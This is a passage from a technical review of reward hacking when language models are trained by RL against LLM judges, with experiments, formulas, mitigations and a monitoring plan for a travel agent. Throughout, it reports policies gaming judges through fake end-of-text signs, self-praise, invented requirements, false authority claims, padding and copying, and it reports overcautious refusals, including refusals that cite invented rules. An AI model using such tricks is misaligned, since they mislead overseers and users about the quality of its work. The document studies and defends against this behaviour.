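The outcome was similar. After training on the gold-standard judge's verdicts, the non-reasoning judge agreed with it on 90.0 per cent of pairs and the reasoning judge on 94.8 per cent. The policy trained with the non-reasoning judge showed severe reward hacking. The policy trained with the reasoning judge did well according to the gold-standard judge, again by giving misleading answers.

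Some of the policy's tricks were familiar, such as false signs that the text had ended and repeated praise for its own answer. It also exploited the comparison between answers by adding requirements to the user's request and then meeting them in its own answer. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's requirements, which put the other answer at a disadvantage because it was written without them.

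On Arena-Hard-V2, this policy scored 90.8 per cent on creative writing and 86.2 per cent on the harder requests, almost the same as o3. Without the benchmark's correction for style, it scored 99.2 and 97.2 per cent. The pairwise policy did much better than the pointwise one on the harder requests, but its judge was an 8B model and the pointwise policy's was a 4B model, so the difference may not be due to pairwise comparison.

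### Which flaw the policy exploits first

A judge can have many flaws, and a developer who finds several before training may want to know which one matters most. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict this by combining how often the policy tries a trick with how often the judge accepts it:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times a$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts per training step, $p$ is the share of the starting policy's attempts that use the trick, and $a$ is the share of cases in which the judge accepts it. Exposure is the number of times per step that the trick should earn a reward at the start of training.

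In one run, the policy made 256 attempts per step. In 2.13 per cent of its attempts, it gave no solution but claimed special authority for saying that the answer was correct. The judge accepted such claims 61 per cent of the time, so their exposure was

$$256 \times 0.0213 \times 0.61 \approx 3.33$$

The judge accepted a second trick even more often, 90 per cent of the time. In this trick, the policy claimed that theorems proved the answer but did no mathematical work. The trick appeared in only 0.59 per cent of the policy's attempts, so its exposure was about 1.36. The policy exploited the first trick, as one would predict from exposure but not from acceptance rates alone.

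Exposure also gives a rough idea of when exploitation will begin. The earlier runs fit the formula

$$t \approx \frac{281}{\text{exposure}^{1.03}}$$

where $t$ is the training step. For an exposure of 3.33 this gives step 82, with a 90 per cent range of 44 to 153. Exploitation began at step 60. The formula is close to a simple rule that a trick takes hold after earning a few hundred rewards.

The experiments tested 14 kinds of trick on seven judges, which decided whether a maths answer matched a stored reference. The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. A trick counted as exploited when the share of wrong answers that used it and fooled the judge rose by at least 5 percentage points in two evaluations in a row. The policy exploited a trick in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first trick exploited was the one with the highest exposure. It also had the highest acceptance rate in 6 of those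 runs and was the policy's most frequent trick in 2.

In further runs, the researchers tested predictions they had recorded before training. They blocked one trick with a fixed rule in four runs. Exposure correctly predicted which trick the policy would exploit first in three of them, while acceptance rate did so in none. In six other runs, they taught the policy only two tricks, chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions, and exposure was correct in all six.

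A judge's accuracy on the policy's normal answers was a poor predictor of whether the policy would exploit it. One judge was 97.9 per cent accurate on these answers, compared with 93.3 per cent for its base model. But it accepted several tricks more often than the base model did, and on hard prompts the policy exploited it in all three runs, compared with one of three for the base model. A test set of normal answers can't measure how a judge responds to answers that the policy has not yet learned to write.

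### Why hard prompts are riskier

Lyu and colleagues compared hard prompts, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, with easy prompts, which it had solved five to seven times. They found exploitation only on the hard prompts. Of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the prompts, 7 showed the policy exploiting the judge on the hard prompts but not the easy ones, and none showed the reverse.

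GRPO's group comparison helps to explain this. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the attempts in a group of eight, and the software uses $G-1$ in the standard deviation, each accepted attempt gets an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

Early in training, the exploitable judges accepted about 20 per cent of attempts on hard prompts, which gives an advantage of 1.87. On easy prompts they accepted about 64 per cent, which gives 0.70. A trick also becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than the average attempt. A trick that the judge accepts 61 per cent of the time does far better than average on hard prompts and slightly worse on easy ones.

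The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause. But the explanation suggests that developers should be especially careful with tasks the policy usually fails. When an agent can't yet plan a good trip, it produces few good plans that could outrank one that merely claims to meet every requirement.

It's unclear how well exposure would predict hacking elsewhere. Without intervention, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 attempts used any of the tricks, so exposure would have been below 0.03 even if the judge had accepted them all. The researchers therefore taught the policy the tricks by adding examples of them to its fine-tuning data. These made up about a quarter of the data in the main runs and 3 to 3.8 per cent in the two-trick runs. Three control runs without these examples had no exploitation in 300 steps.

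Liu and colleagues didn't plant any tricks, but their policies still found effective ones. Most of the rise in their gold-standard scores came after 700 to 1,000 steps. Their judges gave graded scores, which may let a policy develop a trick gradually, because even a partial version can earn slightly more than an honest answer. Exposure works best when a developer already has a list of tricks to count, and a larger policy may find tricks that aren't on the list.

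### What changes when the judge ranks attempts

When the judge ranks attempts, a trick has no fixed acceptance rate, because its reward depends on the other attempts in the group. We can still make some predictions from the arithmetic of win rates, but they are not experimental results.

Suppose that the judge prefers a misleading trip plan to an honest one 80 per cent of the time, and chooses at random between two plans of the same kind. Honest plans have a true quality of 0.7 and misleading ones 0.2. The expected win rates in a group of eight are then:

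| Misleading plans | Win rate of misleading plans | Win rate of honest plans | Average win rate | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 7 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 0.50 | – | 0.50 | 0.20 |

A misleading plan in a group of honest ones has the best chance of winning, so training makes the trick more common. Once every plan uses the trick, it no longer gives any of them an advantage, but training still discourages any honest plan that reappears, because it wins only 20 per cent of its comparisons. Honest plans can become common again only if the judge prefers them more than half the time, for example after a developer fixes the judge.

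Even then, the policy must produce honest plans. If only one plan in 1,000 is honest, about 0.8 per cent of groups of eight will contain one. Lyu and colleagues saw a version of this problem in their pointwise experiments. In six runs, a second trick spread after the first, and each time the judge accepted the second more often than the first. In another run, a trick with a higher acceptance rate had disappeared from the policy's answers, so it never replaced the first.

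Because win rates and rank rewards have a fixed average, the reward curve stays flat while true quality in the table falls from 0.70 to 0.20. With pointwise scores, GRPO would also stop favouring the trick once every attempt used it equally, but the average reward would have risen by then. A developer could mistake that rise for progress, though a sudden jump might lead them to read the outputs, as with the model that put every word in every Connections group.

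RULER's average score isn't a reliable guide either. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem in their pairwise experiment by comparing the policy with a fixed baseline, GPT-4o. That comparison reveals change but not necessarily hacking. If the judge rewards a trick, the policy's win rate against the baseline rises as the policy uses the trick more often.

A strict ranking, which allows no ties, can also keep reinforcing a trick that every attempt already uses, because the judge may give the top rank to the attempt that uses it best.

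One benefit of ranking is that it limits how strongly a single extreme score can affect the update while still rewarding the better honest attempts. Suppose a trick scores far higher than seven honest attempts with nearly equal scores. With pointwise scores, the trick gets an advantage of about 2.65 and every honest attempt gets about −0.38, including the best one. With evenly spaced ranks, the trick gets 1.53 and the best honest attempt gets 1.09.

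When attempts share a prompt, one of them can also affect the scores the judge gives the others. Suppose one plan gets 0.6 and three others get 0.7. The first plan's advantage is −1.73. If it contains text that leads the judge to lower the others to 0.5, its advantage becomes 1.73 although its own score hasn't changed. Gao and colleagues prove that GRPO favours an attempt for lowering the rewards of the rest of its group. The invented requirements in the pairwise experiment show that a policy can learn this kind of trick, which wouldn't work with pointwise scoring.

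### Tests with comparative rewards

The pairwise experiment used win rates as the reward in GRPO, which makes it the most direct test of how ranking within a group affects hacking. The policy still learned to exploit its judge, so ranking doesn't prevent hacking. Whether ranking makes hacking more or less likely is still unclear, because the pointwise and pairwise judges differed.

Kenton and colleagues showed a judge two solutions to a maths problem and gave a reward of 1 to the one it preferred and 0 to the other. The policy learned to hack the judge faster than with pointwise judging, even though both methods used the same number of judgments. The researchers had hoped that seeing a correct solution would make the judge harder to fool. They think comparison trained the policy more efficiently towards the judge's preferences, which depended on more than correctness. They describe the experiment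 as preliminary, and it compared only pairs, not larger groups.

Evidence from image generation, however, suggests that ranking can reduce exploitation. In a further test for Pref-GRPO, Wang and colleagues kept the same pointwise reward model but converted its scores into win rates within each group, which substantially reduced the drift towards dark pictures. The conversion doesn't change which image scores higher, so the benefit must come from the spacing of the rewards. This fits the idea that ranks limit the effect of extreme scores, although training would still reinforce a trick that ranks first.

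*You Only Judge Once* (2026) proposes a reward model that scores several answers together. In two of four GRPO runs that scored answers separately, the model learned to hack the reward, and in one of those it responded to every input with a repeated punctuation mark. The paper attributes this to absolute scores, but the four runs used different training settings, which evidently mattered too.

No published work seems to test reward hacking when a judge scores a whole group of agent trajectories in one call, as RULER does. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* describes a related method for coding agents, where the judge scores all attempts with the same test result together. It raises the reliability concern that scores may depend on the other attempts in the group and on how the prompt presents them, but it does not measure reward hacking.

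To test this directly, researchers could train the same agent twice on customer-service tasks with hidden database checks, once with pointwise scores and once with group scores from the same judge. At regular intervals, they would count how often the judge scored a failed attempt higher than a successful one. If this became more frequent during either run, the agent in that run would be learning to exploit the judge, even if its average reward stayed flat.

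## What limits exploitation of the judge

A policy can exploit its judge while its average reward stays flat, so a developer first needs a way to detect the exploitation. Other remedies limit how training changes the policy or make the reward harder to exploit. Researchers have mostly tested these remedies on single answers with pointwise scores, not on ranked agent trajectories.

### Outside checks during training

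A second judge that isn't used to compute the reward can help detect exploitation of the first. When the rewards are ranks, both judges need a fixed baseline to compare the policy with. Before training, the starting policy can write plans for a set of held-out requests. At regular intervals, both judges compare the current policy's plans for those requests with the original ones. The current policy's win rate starts near 50 per cent with both judges, and the two rates should rise together if the plans are improving.

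*Rubric Dropout*, by researchers at Scale and several universities, did something similar with pointwise scores. It trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much per token, graded the same answers to a separate set of questions. The scores from both models rose until about step 240, when Claude's peaked at 31.2 per cent. Claude's then declined while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72 per cent, and the gap widened from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the score from Claude had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600.

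A widening gap is usually a sign of hacking, but it could also mean that the outside judge marks down the policy's new style for no good reason. The researchers therefore looked at individual criteria. At step 600 on the medical questions, GPT-4o-mini accepted and Claude rejected 41.5 per cent of the criteria, while the reverse happened for 2.5 per cent. Late answers also consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which makes hacking the better explanation.

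*When the Judge Gets Played* (2026), a case study of a policy that had learned to format its answers heavily, describes a way to test whether formatting raised the policy's scores. A model reformats answers from several policies without changing their content, and the judge scores them again. If adding headings raises the scores of plain answers by as much as the trained policy's scores rose, the policy's higher scores came from formatting.

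The gap stays small if both judges have the same flaw, as with the policy that refused requests by citing an invented rule. To reduce this risk, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a panel of three judges from different model families in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They also distinguish a judge that misapplies the rubric from a rubric that leaves something out. To detect omissions, they had judges assess the answers overall without the rubric. Strong judges with the rubric sometimes preferred answers that these judges rated worse. All the judges may still share a weakness, so a developer also needs human reviewers or tasks with known answers.

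Small score differences under a single judge may also be unreliable. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.10 higher than another model over 30 cases when a Haiku model was the judge. With a Claude Sonnet judge, the difference was −0.02, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.11 to 0.08.

Averages can also hide a serious failure on one kind of task. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or abstain. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states. The model trained with that judge then refused 98 per cent of new questions of that kind, but its overall accuracy and abstention rate didn't reveal this. Similarly, a judge that marks down ferry connections could teach a travel-planning agent to avoid islands, and only a breakdown by type of trip would show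 it.

### Limiting the update

GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference model slows exploitation of the judge if the exploit requires a large change in behaviour. But the penalty can also slow useful learning, which requires change too, and a policy can learn some exploits without drifting far.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose penalising something else. Suppose a particular string of brackets confuses a judge into giving full marks, while almost any other string gets none. A tiny change in the policy would then change its average reward a lot, so the gradient is large. If a plan is really good, small changes in wording should matter much less. Gradient regularisation therefore trains the policy to maximise

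$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\lVert\nabla J(\phi)\rVert^2$$

where $J$ is the average reward for a policy with parameters $\phi$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The software computes the gradient twice, once at the current parameters and once a small step along the gradient, and uses the difference to estimate how to reduce the penalty. In one set-up, this lengthened the policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when generating the attempts took 7.4 seconds.

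To test this, the researchers replaced the correctness check on GSM8K, the school word problems, with a small judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The judge saw the correct answer and scored each solution from 1 to 5. Without regularisation, its scores rose sharply while true accuracy peaked early and then collapsed. The policy had learned to add superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags. The table shows accuracy on test problems after training:

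| Training | 0.5B policy, judge | 0.5B policy, rule-based check | 1.5B policy, judge | 1.5B policy, rule-based check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 20.7% | 52.1% | 1.9% | 72.9% |
| Drift penalty | 24.2% | 44.2% | 55.5% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 56.2% | 67.8% | 75.7% |

Ackermann and colleagues say that gradient regularisation prevented the hacking, and the accuracies support this for runs of this length. In a longer run, the policy might still learn to exploit the judge. The policies trained with the judge also remained 8 to 15 points behind those trained with the rule-based check, and the 1.5B results come from single runs.

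The gradient grew as hacking began, so a sudden increase could serve as a warning. But regularisation may do little against a trick that works in many forms. A judge that accepts confident claims as true will probably accept them in many different wordings, so small changes in the policy wouldn't lose the reward. The researchers acknowledge that their method could favour such a flaw and that the gradient would then be misleading, although they didn't observe this.

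The drift penalty can have a similar effect if the developer periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, these resets raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2 to 78.1 per cent. The win rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model barely changed, going from 82.5 to 82.0 per cent. Resets also allow the policy to drift much further from its starting point over a whole run, so they don't suit a developer who wants a firm limit on drift.

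### Dropping part of the rubric

A fixed rubric gives the policy the same targets at every step. If a tidy opening summary always satisfies "well organised", training rewards it on every task. *Rubric Dropout* proposes removing a random share of the criteria from the reward at each step. The judge still checks every criterion in one call, so this requires no extra judging. Every attempt in a group must be scored on the same remaining criteria so that their scores are comparable.

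On average, dropout doesn't change which attempts come out ahead, but it adds noise, mostly to attempts that owe their lead to a single criterion. Suppose one attempt leads the group average by 1 point on each of four criteria, and another leads by 4 points on a single one. If each criterion has a 50 per cent chance of being dropped, both attempts have an expected lead of 2 points. The standard deviation is 1 for the first attempt's lead and 2 for the second's, because the second attempt gets either 4 points or nothing. The paper offers this as an intuition for why dropout might discourage shortcuts, not as a proven mechanism.

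The table shows Claude's average scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy late in training, over steps 400 to 600:

| Criteria dropped | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |
| About 60% | 27.7% | Not tested |

The science results are fairly convincing, because both dropout rates also helped two smaller policies, by 2.1 to 5.3 points. The medical gains are small compared with the variation between runs. The researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter policy on medical questions twice with 50 per cent dropout, and Claude's scores were 26.2 and 23.1 per cent. The score without dropout was 23.2 per cent, so only the first run showed a gain.

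Several criteria often reward the same thing. If three criteria all reward clear structure, dropping each independently with probability 50 per cent removes all three only 12.5 per cent of the time. The paper's block dropout groups such criteria and drops them together, which removes them 50 per cent of the time. Block dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the reported comparisons, but lower in the earlier pair of runs on medical questions with the 4-billion-parameter policy.

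Dropout slowed the decline without stopping it. On science questions, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 67.5 per cent without dropout, while the dropout runs had fallen to about 53 per cent by step 600. Stopping near the peak would therefore have worked better than using dropout and continuing to train. Dropout and early stopping still work well together, because a slower decline means the policy loses less performance if the developer notices the peak late.

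If the judge ranks a whole group, the developer could include a random half of the criteria in each prompt. This doesn't provide the same guarantee of comparable averages, because a judge that sees fewer criteria may apply the remaining ones differently.

### Stronger judges and fresh rewards

Mahmoud and colleagues found that stronger judges reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. Training with a stronger judge also doesn't necessarily give the policy the judge's knowledge. Yue and Vance trained a model with a far stronger judge, but it was no better at choosing which new questions to answer than the untrained model was when it sampled 32 answers and abstained if they disagreed. A stronger judge seems more useful for recognising tricks than for teaching the policy new facts.

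The judge also has to make finer distinctions as the policy improves. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that exploitation comes mainly from an inability to tell excellent answers from very good ones. This fits the problem that attempts become similar late in training. A rubric that separated poor trip plans from decent ones at the start may need new criteria once every plan is decent.

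Updating the judge or reward model with the policy's current output helps limit exploitation, because an old reward model may not have been trained on behaviour that the policy has since learned. These updates require new labels. Ackermann and colleagues trace the idea to 2017 work on learning from human preferences, in which researchers kept updating the reward model with new data from the current policy.

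*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses a language model as an auditor. The auditor reads groups of current answers with their scores and looks for flaws that the higher-scoring answers share, such as padding or formulaic openings. It writes each flaw as a negative criterion, and the reward penalises answers that meet it. This suits GRPO well because the auditor examines the same within-group differences that drive the update. The method won't help if the auditor also misses the flaw, and the auditor could mistake a harmless habit of good answers for a flaw.

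Updating the judge also means that earlier and later scores can't be compared directly to measure progress. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) points out that a change of judge can change a score even when the answers stay the same. A developer should have the old and new judges score the same stored trajectories before switching, and switch only between groups.

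### Vetoes, and penalties that backfire

A program can veto an attempt that fails a check, however highly the judge ranks it. Suppose a judge ranks four trip plans and puts plan A first, but plan A includes a hotel that doesn't exist. The veto moves A to last place, which changes its advantage from 1.34 to −1.34, and the other three move up. If all four plans fail, they should get equal rewards, because keeping the judge's order would reinforce some of the failed plans.

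*CheckerBench* (2026) applies the same principle in an evaluation of coding agents, where the judge cannot override a failed test or risk check. In training, such a veto guards only against failures that the program checks for. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, reports growing interest in combining several layers of reward. It cautions that even rewards based on the state of the environment can be incomplete or open to gaming.

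A model can learn to exploit a poorly chosen check instead of the judge. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a small model on maths problems with a reward for format alone. Its answers were in the right format 97 per cent of the time, but its accuracy improved by only 16 to 30 per cent as much as with an exact answer check. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) rewarded a model for the share of an answer's citations that referred to genuine statutes. The model learned to cite genuine statutes repeatedly, which raised that share without improving the legal work.

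Penalties aimed at known tricks can also make the policy worse. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer questions from supplied passages. The reward was the share of sentences that the passages supported, according to a small checking model rather than a ranking judge. Copying a passage is an easy way to get a supported sentence, so the researchers tried adding either a drift penalty or a penalty for copying:

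| Training | Reward | Words copied | Average length | Refusals | Contains known answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 words | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Plain GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 words | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With drift penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 words | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 words | 64.5% | 20.2% |

The copying penalty reduced copying, but the policy refused most questions and was right even less often than with no penalty. The drift penalty did less damage, though refusals more than doubled and more sentences contained no information beyond the question. In both cases the reward still rose above its starting value, so a developer who tracked only copying and reward would have thought the penalty worked.

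Pham and colleagues had more success with a veto on individual sentences. A sentence earned credit only if the policy had written it, it added information beyond the question and the passages supported it. GRPO then compared each sentence with all the others in the group, so a sentence that failed any test tied for last place and was never reinforced. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the median error rate in the policy's own sentences fell by 38 per cent, and the median number of supported ones rose by 46 per cent. However, two judges that compared whole answers rated the trained model's only about as good as the untrained model's. For a trip planner, a similar veto could deny credit to individual recommendations that no tool result supports.

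### A monitoring plan for a travel agent

Suppose a developer trains the travel-planning agent for 600 steps, with a judge that ranks groups of eight plans. Before training, the developer sets aside 200 requests across several types of trip and stores the starting policy's plans for them. A program can check some facts for every request, such as opening hours, ferry times and the total price. The developer also tests whether known tricks fool the judge, using the same prompt and settings as in training, as Lyu and colleagues did. A short trial run with a deliberately biased judge, like those of Wang and colleagues, would test whether the checks below detect reward hacking.

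| When | What to log or check |
|---|---|
| Every step | Rankings and explanations, failed judge calls, vetoes, plan length, tool calls, drift and gradient size |
| Every 50 steps | Both judges' win rates against the stored plans, and the share of plans that pass the factual checks, all broken down by type of trip |
| Every 100 steps | People read 20 of the plans that the training judge liked best |
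| Every 200 steps | People compare 100 current plans with the stored ones, without knowing which is which |

Each judge compares every pair in both orders. The outside judge comes from another model family and reads the tool outputs as well as the plan. Assuming, as before, 8,000 tokens per trajectory, each judge reads about 6.9 million tokens per check. If the outside judge costs $3 per million tokens and the training judge $1, a check costs about $28. Twelve checks cost roughly $330, on top of the $650 to $730 for the training rewards. Checking every 20 steps would cost more than the rewards.

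Some changes between checks will be noise. If the two judges disagree on 30 per cent of the requests, the gap between their win rates has a standard error of up to 4 points, and a change in the gap up to 5.5. The developer therefore treats growth of 11 points as a warning. The run might go like this:

| Step | Training judge's win rate | Outside judge's win rate | Gap | Plans passing factual checks |
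|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 62% |
| 100 | 62% | 60% | 2 | 70% |
| 200 | 73% | 67% | 6 | 77% |
| 250 | 79% | 64% | 15 | 74% |
| 300 | 85% | 58% | 27 | 66% |

At step 250, the gap has grown by more than 11 points since step 100, so the developer reads the plans on which the judges disagree. The run continues for now because the outside judge's win rate has fallen only once, by 3 points. Any of these results should stop it:

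- The gap has grown by at least 11 points, and the outside judge's win rate has been below its best for two checks in a row.
- The share of plans that pass the factual checks falls at least 10 points below its best while either judge's win rate rises.
- People prefer the starting policy's plans more often than the current ones.
- Readers find the same misleading trick in several of the 20 plans.

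The first two conditions are met at step 300, so the developer stops the run and returns to the policy from step 200. If the outside judge had also reached 85 per cent, the gap would have been zero, but the developer would still have stopped the run because factual accuracy fell. Reading plans protects against tricks that neither the judge nor the program detects. If 15 per cent of the plans use a trick, a sample of 20 has a 96 per cent chance of containing at least one that does.

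A wider gap alone isn't a reason to stop if the outside judge's win rate and factual accuracy are still rising. The policy may be learning some tricks while its plans also improve. A sharp fall on one type of trip deserves attention even if the averages look good. But with 40 requests per type, only large changes will stand out from the noise.

Before restarting training, the developer finds out what the policy was exploiting, changes the judge or adds a veto, and has the new judge rank the stored plans from step 300. If the new judge still favours the misleading plans, more training will bring the problem back. The final evaluation needs new requests and human graders, because the developer has already used the outside judge to help choose which version of the policy to keep.
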